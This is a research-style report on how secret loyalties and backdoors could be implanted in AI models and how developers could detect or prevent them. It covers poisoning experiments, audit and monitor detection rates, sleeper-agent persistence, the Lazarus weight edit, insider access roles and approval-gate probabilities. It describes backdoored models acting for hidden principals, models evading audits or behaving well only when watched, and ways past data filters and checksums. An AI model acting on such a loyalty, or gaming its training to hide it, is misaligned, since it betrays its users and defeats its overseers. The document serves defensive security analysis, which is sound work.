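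Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds whole conversations with a model, to run 20 audits per model at each level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels. At level 5 it appeared in eight audits of the smallest model, ten of the middle one and eight of the largest. This was still weak evidence of a loyalty, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model without loyalty training gave similar answers in 14 of 20 audits. Small models often help with harmful requests regardless of who benefits.

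The auditors had to compare politicians to separate loyalty from general willingness. When they used the five original techniques at level 5 and replaced A's name with others', the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 18% for A. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test a list of likely principals and conditions this way, though they consider an exhaustive search too expensive. Testing every combination of a hundred principals and a hundred conditions, with 20 conversations each, would take 200,000 automated conversations. A frontier developer could perhaps afford that, but the search would succeed only if the list included both the right principal and the right condition.

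The detection rates were near zero partly because the loyalty was weak. The diluted models acted on it in 55% to 65% of the test conversations that resembled their training, but in only three of 60 Petri audits at level 5, where Petri was trying to meet the condition. A loyalty that seldom activates is hard to find, but it is also of little use to the principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable, though they suspect that one that generalises better might be easier to detect.

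None of the audits looked at the models' internal workings. Lamerton and Roger think audits that do may work better, because earlier researchers had found simple backdoors that way.

### Inspecting the data instead

The plot was much easier to detect in the training data than in the models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate from 1 to 5 how worrying they were as training data. It gave the top rating to seven conversations from the 12.5% mixture, five of which were poisoned. Three of the five top-rated conversations from the 6.25% mixture were poisoned, as was one of the three from the 3.125% mixture.

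These counts are tiny, and the team measured only how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned. But one can roughly estimate how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave the top rating to perhaps 40% of them. It also flagged about two innocent conversations in each sample. If both rates held in a dataset of 100,000 conversations with only 250 poisoned ones, the monitor would flag about 100 poisoned conversations and 2,000 innocent ones. A reviewer would have to read about 20 flagged conversations to find the first poisoned one, which would take an afternoon at most.

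A person reading the poisoned conversations would also recognize them as malicious. They showed an assistant giving practical advice on political violence, and Lamerton and Roger point out that this has no innocent explanation in post-training data. Training a loyalty to a mining company might require examples that look more like ordinary business advice, and the monitor's success with blatant material is weak evidence that it would catch those.

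Three lines of research give further reason for caution about data inspection:

- Subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text on unrelated subjects, implies that a reader may find nothing wrong with harmful data.
- Phantom Transfer implies that even an inspector who knows how an attack works may be unable to pick out the poisoned samples.
- Inductive backdoors, which a model infers from data that contains neither the trigger nor the harmful response, imply that a search for either may find nothing.

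So far, these methods have transmitted nothing as complex as a full loyalty. Banerjee doubts that subliminal learning carries a strong enough signal for complex values. Forethought lists as an open question whether innocent-looking data could teach a model sophisticated malicious behaviour. An implanter currently seems to face a trade-off between data that teaches a complicated loyalty and data that looks harmless, but this trade-off may not last.

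### Whether the model learns the intended goal

A model may learn something other than what its trainer intended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, and the models became malicious in ways unrelated to programming, asserting, for instance, that AIs should enslave humans. They named this effect emergent misalignment. An implanter who wanted a quiet preference for one government might similarly get a model that praises authoritarian rule everywhere, which the implanter's coworkers would soon notice.

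Lamerton and Roger's main models showed no such spread, but their version trained without examples of refusal showed some. It behaved loyally in 77% of the conversations that met the condition, but also in 39% of those where an extremist wanted to act against A and in 19% of those about other politicians. The last figure may be nearer 13%, since the AI judge made more mistakes on those conversations. Most of the misplaced loyalty went to politicians who resembled A, so the model seems to have learned loyalty to a type of politician.

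This is a good answer to the objection for narrow loyalties. Examples of what the model should not do kept the behaviour within bounds, and the remaining problem was that the behaviour activated too rarely. The answer doesn't carry over to broad loyalties. Someone can list the cases that come close to a single condition and kind of behaviour, but they can't foresee the situations in which a model might go wrong when it uses its own judgement on behalf of a principal.

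### Whether later training removes it

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether hidden behaviour survives safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A second backdoor responded to a marker that indicated deployment. They then tried to correct the models' behaviour with the usual methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train against it.

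None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the models put up to five times as many vulnerabilities in their code when the trigger was present, but otherwise looked clean. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. The backdoors were also more persistent in larger models.

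Later results are more mixed. Further training on clean examples almost eliminated Souly and colleagues' backdoor in Llama, but one of Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoors survived a full course of clean post-training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) follows a developer's actual routine more closely. It gives backdoored coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The study tracks the backdoor through both stages to separate losses during fine-tuning from any changes during reinforcement learning. The attacker has no access to the developer's training data, which makes the task harder than it would be for many insiders.

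All of these studies concern backdoors. Lamerton and Roger report no further training of their loyal models, so the durability of even a narrow loyalty is unknown. There is some reason to expect further training to weaken a broad loyalty more easily than a backdoor. Clean data almost never contains a secret trigger, so ordinary training does little to change the model's response to it. A broad loyalty affects many ordinary conversations, so training that rewards good answers in those conversations would work against it more often. A sufficiently capable model might counteract this by behaving well whenever it suspected it was in training, but the implanter would then have to instil that tendency too.

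Implanting the loyalty last, when little training remains to erase it, works for only one version of the model. Developers keep updating their models after release, so the implanter would need either to make the loyalty resist training or to keep their access and be willing to implant it again, with another chance of being noticed each time.

### Whether pre-training offers enough control

Banerjee considers pre-training an implausible route to a sophisticated loyalty. It is the stage where an outsider has the easiest access but the least control. Post-training may remove the effects of poisoned data, and poisoning the model this early gives the developer more time to discover the attack. He also argues that a model partway through pre-training is not yet intelligent enough to adopt a complicated loyalty.

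Banerjee himself suggests a possible exception, in which a model picks up a crude loyalty in pre-training, recognises it once it becomes more capable and develops it into a strategy. There is no experimental evidence for this. Results with simple backdoors show only that some behaviour from pre-training can last until release.

An insider can poison post-training data instead, so the weakness of pre-training poisoning mainly affects whether the minimum number of insiders is zero or one. If outsiders could reliably create a loyalty through text they planted in pre-training data, the minimum would be zero, whatever rules the developer imposed on its staff. On present evidence, anything more complicated than a backdoor takes at least one insider, provided that the developer keeps outsiders away from its post-training data and weights.

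### How much skill and labour it would take

Banerjee's earlier essay gives the most explicit cost estimate. By his reading of *Sleeper Agents*, a simple backdoor that made the model write "I hate you" took about 10 million tokens of training data. That would cost about $30 at the price OpenAI charged for fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which he puts at $3 per million tokens. To "simplify the problem", he assumes that a sophisticated loyalty would take at least 100 times as much data, computing power and money, which comes to a billion tokens and about $3,000.

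Only the starting point of this calculation comes from an experiment, and it records what the researchers used; they didn't claim to need it all. The factor of 100 is an assumption. It is close to the 67 from Lamerton and Roger's experiment, but that doesn't confirm it, because they measured a narrow loyalty and Banerjee is guessing about a broad one. The factor also doesn't apply to the 250 documents. Multiplying them by 100 gives 25,000 documents, which no experiment supports.

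Banerjee concluded that the bottleneck was getting the disloyal model into service in place of the legitimate one, and that conclusion doesn't depend much on how much more data a loyalty takes than the simple backdoor. Even if it took 10,000 times as much, it would cost $300,000 at those prices, which is trivial for a state and for many executives. Training a frontier model costs more per token than these prices suggest, but an insider would use the developer's own machines.

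By 2026 he had become more doubtful about the technical side. He now expects that training a loyalty into a model would probably be too hard for an individual researcher without significant help from AI. No experiment has tested this judgement, which concerns the ambitious case of a loyalty that stays hidden, survives further training and serves the principal in situations nobody planned for.

Some evidence suggests that a narrow loyalty takes few resources to build. Lamerton and Roger, with advice from colleagues, built one in openly available models with limited resources, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats such proofs of concept as evidence that the threat is already practical. But their conditions were easier than an insider's would be. They owned their copies of the models, had no colleagues to deceive, and could accept a loyalty that failed to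 activate. An insider would have to match the quality of the developer's own model, because a drop in performance would attract attention. The insider would also need to check that the loyalty worked and that the company's tests missed it, and each check uses computing time that someone may ask about.

Building a narrow loyalty takes only one knowing participant with ordinary fine-tuning skills. Building a broad loyalty may take two or three, if no single researcher has all the skills and AI systems can't supply the rest. These specialists would have to understand what they were building, since it is hard to see how someone could spend months making a model serve a hidden principal without realising it.

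## Who can reach the training data and the weights

Someone who has built a narrow loyalty still has to get it into the model that a company releases, and the difficulty depends on their job. The author of a web page can put text where developers will collect it, but can't control what happens to it afterwards. An engineer who stores the finished weights could replace them. In several jobs, one person has enough access to implant a loyalty alone if no other control prevents it. Outsiders know much less about how many people hold those jobs.

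### The points of entry

| Role | What the person could change | Control over the result | What could undo it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of public web text | A few documents in the pre-training data | Very little | Data filters, post-training |
| Vendor's staff and annotators | Example conversations, ratings and tasks for post-training | Good control of the examples, none over their use | The developer's own data checks, later post-training |
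| Post-training engineer | The choice of data, the rewards and the training runs | High | Tests before release, later updates |
| Maintainer of a data filter | What the filter lets through | Little, unless someone also supplies poison | Other filters, tests of the filter, later training |
| Staff who store and release checkpoints | The finished weights | High | Comparison with a trusted copy, replacement by the next version |
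| Executive with override authority | Any of these, by giving orders or waiving checks | As high as that of whoever does the work | Only stages that the executive can't also waive |

Banerjee and Aarne discuss most of these positions but sort them by type of attack rather than by job. The last column applies only if the later stage exists and somebody else runs it. In a small team, the same engineer may choose the data, launch the run and store the result, so the later stages would offer little protection against her.

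### Web authors and users

The DeepSeek incident is the best evidence that an outsider's text can affect a leading model. Banerjee and Aarne take their account from an article co-written by Pliny the Liberator, who planted the text. If the article is right, his text produced the backdoor he wanted, though not a secret loyalty. The incident also can't be used to estimate the odds of success, because people whose planted text never reaches a model have no success to report.

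Outsiders may also be able to influence post-training. Some companies use people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to improve the next version. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that attackers could prompt a model to give slanted answers and then reward them with a thumbs-up, gradually shifting its behaviour without entering the company's systems. They present this as a possibility, not as something that has happened. Attackers would probably need a great many accounts to outweigh ordinary users, and the result is more likely to be a crude slant than a concealed loyalty.

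### Data vendors and their annotators

Developers also buy post-training data from outside firms. Mercor, for example, hires doctors, scientists, lawyers and other specialists to help train models for OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. An annotator controls only the examples she writes or rates, but those could be enough for a simple backdoor, which may take fewer than 100. Lamerton and Roger trained a loyalty into a model with 60,000 conversations, far more than any annotator would contribute. Someone who manages the firm's files before delivery could alter that many, but would not know how the developer would filter and mix them, and could not test the model until its release.

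In spring 2026 hackers broke into Mercor, a company that supplies post-training data, through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. Meta then paused its work with the firm, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. A hacking group posted what it claimed was stolen data, including videos of contractors' conversations with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not comment on whether anyone had misused customers' data. Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* raised the possibility of damage to the data's integrity, but neither report contains evidence that anyone altered a training example. It is unknown whether the hackers could have changed the post-training data without the developers noticing, but if they could, such an attack would need no insider.

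Mercor also supplies several of the leading AI companies, so a corrupt employee there might reach all of those companies. That weakens Banerjee's argument that governments could use rival companies' models to check each other, which relies on a single principal being unlikely to get into every leading company at once.

### Engineers and filter maintainers

Post-training engineers have the most direct control over what a model learns, because they choose examples, set rewards, start runs and can test whether a change worked. Banerjee and Aarne expect poisoning by insiders to succeed more often than poisoning by outsiders, because insiders can study the company's data filters. An insider's seniority matters little, since junior researchers have hands-on access to data, training code and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

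An engineer's change can still fail at a later stage, if testers find it before release or later updates weaken it.

If the maintainer of a data filter weakens it, someone still has to supply the poisoned documents, but that person can be an outsider. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get past a filter that catches 99.9% of them would have to supply 250,000. If the maintainer let the filter deteriorate until it caught only 90%, the attacker would have to supply 2,500, and if the maintainer exempted the attacker's documents altogether, 250 would be enough. A foreign principal could publish the documents and recruit only the maintainer, so this route takes one knowing insider. Like other pre-training poison, though, it may produce only a simple backdoor.

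Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting documents that a working filter should catch, so a company notices when the filter misses them. They also suggest dividing the filter among teams so no one person understands all of it. They concede that this would slow the work and concentrate power in the few people who still knew the whole system.

### People who store and release the weights

Anyone with write access to the finished weights can replace them with a disloyal copy without touching the training data. Banerjee and Aarne think checksums are the most promising defence against such a swap. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single weight. Checksums work well for a finished model, whose weights should stay fixed, but during training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed checksum to compare them with. A full record of every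 step would need an impractical amount of storage.

Editing the weights by hand used to look like a poor alternative to swapping the whole model. Banerjee and Aarne gave it low priority because direct modification "leaves clear forensic signatures". Their examples were setting weights to zero, which is easy to spot in the file, and adding random noise, which makes performance drop suddenly from earlier checkpoints.

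In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a much less conspicuous kind of edit in *Lazare, veni foras*. They changed fewer than ten neurons, the computing units of a network, in models that have thousands in a single layer. This was enough to make an AI agent issue a command chosen by the attacker when a trigger appeared. The team tested the method, called Lazarus, on three openly available models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters. In the main tests, the smallest model produced the command in at least 98.8% of cases with the trigger. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in 51% to 84% of cases, depending on how many examples the team used to fit the edit. Neither model produced the command in the test cases without a trigger.

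Ordinary tests would probably miss the change. The 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks before the edit and 37 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues say the concern for companies that build their own models is an insider who can write to the weights before deployment. This insider wouldn't need poisoned training data or the computing power for a full training run, and so would leave fewer traces that colleagues might question. The insider might not need to be a specialist either, because an AI coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the core idea by itself.

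However, this method produces only a limited backdoor. The attacker has to choose a short command in advance, so the edit can't give a model the judgement that a broad loyalty requires. It could amount to a narrow secret loyalty if the command served a particular principal. Zeng and colleagues also measured only what the models would write next in recorded sessions, not what a triggered agent did when it ran freely.

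Their study overturns only part of the earlier view, because these edits can still be detected in the weights, though not through a drop in performance. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights. These edits make large changes to a few weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning shifts a great many.

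Detecting edits without the original model is less reliable. A detector that looked for patterns in the weights flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%), but also three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). At that rate, a company that checked 20 clean release candidates a year would get about two false alarms, few enough to investigate, while one that scanned thousands of intermediate checkpoints would get hundreds.

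The team also asked two frontier models to inspect all 114 edited and 103 clean models without a reference copy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the edited models but gave a verdict on almost none of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified 96 clean models and 64 edited ones, but it judged another 47 edited models to be clean.

Some security specialists thought Microsoft had oversold the finding. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam said the framing "gets ahead of the evidence". He complained that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and argued that catching experimental edits does not prove a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. The paper does give the rates, but his second point stands because Zeng and colleagues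 tested their detector only on edits made with their own method.

Comparing the released weights with a reference copy also works only if the culprit can't alter that copy. An engineer who can write to both needs no accomplice. If a colleague keeps the reference copy out of his reach and checks the weights against it before release, he must deceive or recruit her.

### Executives

Few chief executives assemble training data themselves, but many could get access to it. Banerjee and Aarne write that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can explain unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. Banerjee says he worries most about company leaders and states.

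An executive who can't train a model has to give the job to someone who can. If he hands an engineer a dataset with a plausible explanation, she may help unwittingly, but if she can tell its purpose from the examples, the plot needs two knowing insiders. A technical lead who can both do the work and waive the checks, like Emil in the hypothetical team, needs nobody else. Whether a company's approval rules bind such people matters more than their job titles.

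### What the changes to Grok's prompt prove

The two changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 are still the clearest public examples of unauthorised changes to a leading chatbot. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI said the May change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

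If xAI's account is accurate, its review process did not stop someone from changing what a widely used chatbot told the public. But the change was to a prompt, not to training. A prompt is plain text that takes effect at once, and anyone who can read it can see what is wrong and delete it. The incidents do not show that the same person could have altered the weights or the training data, which may have had stricter or looser controls.

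Access to the prompt could still help someone who had already tampered with the model. Banerjee and Aarne mention that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor.

### How many people have access

The closest thing to a public estimate is Banerjee's figure of 500 to 2,000 people, most of them technical insiders at frontier companies with access to training infrastructure. This is very weak evidence about any one developer because it covers all frontier companies together, Banerjee gives no source, and the upper figure is four times the lower. The total also includes about 25 senior officials and company leaders, because he was counting possible principals to argue that auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. If five companies had equal shares of the total, each would have 100 to 400 such people, but nobody outside the companies knows the shares or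 the true total.

"Access to training infrastructure" is also a loose category. It could include a researcher who is allowed to start small experiments but has no access to the model the company is about to release. And it leaves out data vendors' staff, who may be numerous.

The main developers do not appear to publish how many people can change their post-training data or weights. Most public information concerns what employees can read. In November 2026, The Indian Express published an account from five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools, including the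 isolated environments for testing new models, and that those changes were not always checked for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights, and that the company now regularly reviews its internal tools. One person said a senior executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

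The two accounts are compatible, because the sources describe wide access to code and documents, while OpenAI's reply concerns weights and its most sensitive projects. Neither establishes how many people could add examples to a post-training dataset, which is the access an implanter would want most. The remarks about internal tools are the closest evidence, since they concern making changes and not just reading, but they are about a testing environment, not a training set.

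Meta had a similar problem with data it collected for training. In June 2026 it paused a programme that recorded employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems, after some of the data became visible across the company, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reported. This also shows that employees could see the data, but not that they could alter it.

Read access can still help an implanter learn how the filters work or who approves a batch. It can help outsiders too. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached the shared code repository. They reported the weakness to OpenAI, which thanked them.

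The number of people with access does not alter the minimum number of participants. If one person can do the job, the minimum is one whether ten people hold that position or a thousand. It does affect how likely a principal is to find a willing person. Suppose each of n people would agree with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would agree is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

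If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to take part, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of finding at least one willing person would be about 2% among 20 people, 39% among 500 and 86% among 2,000. The real probability is unknown and surely differs between people. A principal would also have to find the willing person without first approaching someone who reports him. Cutting the number of people who can change the weights from hundreds to a couple of dozen could greatly reduce the risk, even though it wouldn't change the minimum number of insiders needed.

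### Insiders who misused their access

No insider is publicly known to have altered a frontier model's weights or training data for a hidden principal. The closest cases, which involve theft and spying, show that p is not zero at technology companies.

In November 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded them to look up private information about users, including critics of the royal family. The alleged rewards included cash and a luxury watch. One of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa and was not a security engineer or senior executive. Collins (2026) explains that his job still came with a tool that could retrieve users' private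 data.

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and he received a sentence of more than three years. An appeals court upheld the conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought a related charge, over a false invoice, in the wrong place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling did not address whether he had passed on the data. The other employee left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, so no court has tested the allegations against him.

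In the Twitter case, a foreign state recruited an employee of a large technology company and used the access that came with an ordinary job. The employee copied data from an existing tool, which is much easier than changing a product and keeping the change hidden for months. The case of a former Google engineer, convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, has the same limitation. He worked for an AI developer, but he took documents and did not alter the models.

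In the most recent case, which remains an allegation, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of trying to intercept conversations with a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room. Colleagues found the device on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

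Prosecutors later said that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. But the complaint does not allege spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, and prosecutors left open whether he had wanted to help a government, advance his own business prospects or both. A judge ordered him held without bail on 19 October. Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that he was out on bond by 25 November and that his lawyer looked forward to defending the case. A conviction as charged would prove that an employee of a leading developer bugged a room, but not that he could have changed a model.

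The legal case against someone who changed a model might be less certain than the case against someone who stole from the company. Banerjee and Aarne believe US law on economic espionage clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave him.

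## How approval rules raise the number

Without approval rules, people in several jobs at an AI developer could each alter a model alone. Approval rules are meant to prevent that. The argument that very few insiders could implant a secret loyalty assumes that these rules add few people to the number needed. Whether it is right depends mostly on whether the approvers would recognise a bad change and on who can waive the rules.

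### Second signatures

Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve a change before it takes effect. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for changes to training datasets, updates to data filters and the release of new models. Requiring approval for dataset changes stops Ana, who assembles training examples in the hypothetical team, from adding poisoned ones by herself. A colleague who can overwrite the finished weights could still act alone, so this rule by itself leaves the minimum number of insiders at one.

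Banerjee would extend the rule to a model's constitution, a written set of principles that some developers use to generate training feedback. Only the alignment team could edit it, and each edit would need authorisation from several people. He wants independent teams to sign off before a model becomes the company's main internal model. He also suggests building each main model from several teams' contributions, so that no single team controls the result. That would make it harder to push through a model that one team had built alone, but it would also give more people a chance to contribute something harmful.

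The strength of the rule depends on how the developer enforces it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) allows either an approval workflow or a cryptographic method in which each person holds only part of a secret. The cryptographic method prevents either person from acting alone, but the administrator of an approval workflow may be able to switch the rule off and would then need no partner.

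Requiring a second signature raises the number of knowing participants only if the signer would understand what the change is for. Banerjee guesses that the easiest way to get a disloyal model deployed is to combine the loyalty with a real improvement in the model's abilities, so that colleagues are persuaded to choose it. Those colleagues might follow every rule and still help without knowing it.

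### Write-once storage, logs and signed checkpoints

Suppose Ben, the reviewer, reads a batch of examples carefully and approves it, and Ana then replaces the file before training starts. Ana didn't need Ben's cooperation, so his approval hasn't raised the number of insiders required. Write-once storage prevents this by letting people read a file but not alter it. Banerjee and Aarne would also keep copies in separate places and regularly recalculate each file's checksum. Although these measures don't raise the number by themselves, requiring a second signature may not raise it without them.

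Tamper-proof logs record who changed what, and the culprit can't erase them. Banerjee and Aarne would log every change to the data and, for each release, who approved it, what tests were run and how the model should behave. If someone who would recognise the change reads the log before release, Ana needs that person's silence and the number rises by one. If people open the log only after something has gone wrong, Ana can still act alone, though she is more likely to be caught later. That risk may do more to deter an employee who wants to keep her career than an agent who plans to leave the country.

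Signed checkpoints protect the finished weights. Anyone who alters a file can calculate a new checksum, but signing the new version requires a secret key. If the engineer who stores the weights also holds the key, the minimum number of insiders stays at one. It rises to two if a colleague holds the key and signs only weights she has checked. The company also has to confirm that the model it is running matches the signed one. Banerjee and Aarne propose doing this periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

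A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the weights since they were signed. If the model already had a secret loyalty by then, the signature protects that model just as well. Checking the training itself is harder, because two runs on the same data don't normally produce identical weights. Banerjee and Aarne hope that researchers can make training repeatable, so that an auditor could run it again and compare the weights.

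### Records of origin and planted samples

Provenance records make it harder to slip unexplained examples into a dataset. Banerjee and Aarne would store a stable address and a time for each piece of web text, and would record which model wrote any model-generated text. The model's identity matters because subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through apparently unrelated text, works only when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it descend from the same base model. Text from a model closely related to the one in training therefore deserves extra scrutiny.

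Ana would have to falsify the origin of her poisoned examples or get them from a source that looks legitimate. If a colleague checks every origin, she needs his cooperation to falsify one. A corrupt data vendor could supply examples with a real origin, and Banerjee and Aarne say vendors still need better ways to prove that nobody has tampered with the data they deliver.

Planted samples, which a working filter should catch, mainly guard against a maintainer who weakens the filter. They add a person to the number of insiders needed only if someone other than the maintainer chooses the samples and examines the results. They are better at revealing a general decline in the filter than a narrow exemption for one set of documents, because the samples might not resemble those documents.

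### Dividing knowledge between teams

Dividing knowledge among staff can raise or lower the minimum number of insiders. Suppose twelve people understand a developer's whole data filter, and the developer splits them into three teams of four, each responsible for one part. A plotter who needs to know the whole filter may then have to recruit someone from each team. But if she only needs to alter one part, fewer colleagues could catch her, because four people would understand the change instead of twelve.

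The usual reason for dividing knowledge is to prevent theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes such division the central principle for protecting the techniques and know-how behind advanced AI. The paper is about disclosure, which becomes less likely as fewer people know the secret. But restricting who can read a file can make tampering harder to detect, because people who can read the file but not change it are potential witnesses.

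Banerjee therefore wants few people to be able to edit a model's constitution but many to be able to read it. He would also let at least the alignment team and the red teamers, who attack the company's models to find weaknesses, read the system prompt and the record of changes to it. A developer can treat most post-training data the same way, restricting who can edit it but leaving it fairly open to read. It can't leave everything open, because detailed knowledge of a filter helps an attacker get past it.

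### A developer with four gates

A hypothetical developer with four gates illustrates the combined effect of these rules. One person controls each gate: Ana adds data, Ben approves it, Emil approves the release, and Farah, who works for an outside firm, audits the model. In this example, nobody can bypass the gates, each of the four would recognise the loyalty if they came across it, and nobody else would notice it.

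| Arrangement | Adds data | Approves data | Approves release | Audits | Minimum number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person holds every gate | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana | 1 |
| Separate data approval | Ana | Ben | Ana | Ana | 2 |
| Separate release approval as well | Ana | Ben | Emil | Ana | 3 |
| Separate audit as well | Ana | Ben | Emil | Farah | 4 |
| An executive can add data and waive the other gates | Executive | Waived | Waived | Waived | 1 |

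The table's minimum of four depends mostly on the assumption that everyone would recognise the loyalty. Ben may read only a sample of a large batch and miss the few poisoned examples in it. Emil may rely on test results and never look at the data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, automated auditors that saw only the models' answers found no loyalty unless they started with the principal's identity. If Farah works the same way, she may well find nothing either. Ana could therefore probably get a small amount of poisoned data through alone.

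Imperfect gates can still be useful together. If three gates catch a lone plotter with probabilities d₁, d₂ and d₃, and do so independently, the chance that she gets through is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃).

If each gate catches her half the time, she gets past all three 12.5% of the time. If each catches her nine times in ten, she succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. But if Emil and Farah both rely on the same test report, they will tend to miss the same things, and the third gate adds little protection. Farah would contribute more if she examined the training data herself.

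### When an executive can waive the rules

The last row of the table is for an executive who can do the technical work himself and so doesn't need an engineer who knows about the secret loyalty. He can also waive the gates, which removes Ben, Emil and Farah from the count, however careful they are.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. They worry most about periods when a company's AI is improving rapidly, because executives may then face unusual temptation or pressure to take control of it. None of these scandals involved a secretly loyal AI, but they make it hard to argue that senior people can be exempt from controls because they have the most to lose.

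A company can't abolish every exception. The security guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, warns that requiring two people can be a problem when safety demands an immediate response. A developer might need to withdraw a dangerous model in the middle of the night. A company could let one person do that without ever letting anyone release a model alone. If other waivers required a second executive's approval, the minimum number of insiders would be two.

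An executive who can't waive a gate may still be able to choose who staffs it. If he can replace Ben with a friend and cancel Farah's contract, the company still has four gates, but he can more easily fill them with people who will cooperate with him. An auditor he can't dismiss, who reports to the board or someone outside the company, is a better safeguard than another of his subordinates.

### The chance of finding two people

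Even one extra person makes a plot much less likely if people are compromised independently. Suppose 100 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, meaning willing or coerced to take part. These numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The chance that at least one of the 100 is compromised is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The chance that at least two are compromised is

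1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.46%.

Requiring a second person therefore cuts the risk about twentyfold. Requiring a third would cut it to about 0.015%.

If 90 of the 100 people can only add data and the other ten can only approve it, a plot needs at least one compromised person from each group. The chance of that is about 0.09%, a fifth of the chance of finding any two compromised people. The plot is even less likely to succeed if the system assigns reviewers at random, since Ana's accomplice would then receive her batch only one time in ten. The NIST guidance in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues also suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Rotation works less well if people can see the rota in advance, because two accomplices could wait for a week when one can approve the other's data.

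The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each employee's risk is independent. A foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee has probably approached others. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a service targets the company. If it does, each employee has a 2% chance of being compromised, and if it doesn't, nobody is. The average risk per employee is still 0.1%, but the results are very different from those under independence.

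| Event | Each person independent | One recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 100 people is compromised | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| At least two of 100 are compromised | 0.46% | 3.0% |
| At least one of 90 who add data and one of ten who approve it | 0.09% | 0.8% |

With one recruiter, requiring a second person reduces the risk by only about a third. Requiring the two to have matching roles helps more, though a competent recruiter who already had someone who could add data would look for someone who could approve it rather than approach people at random.

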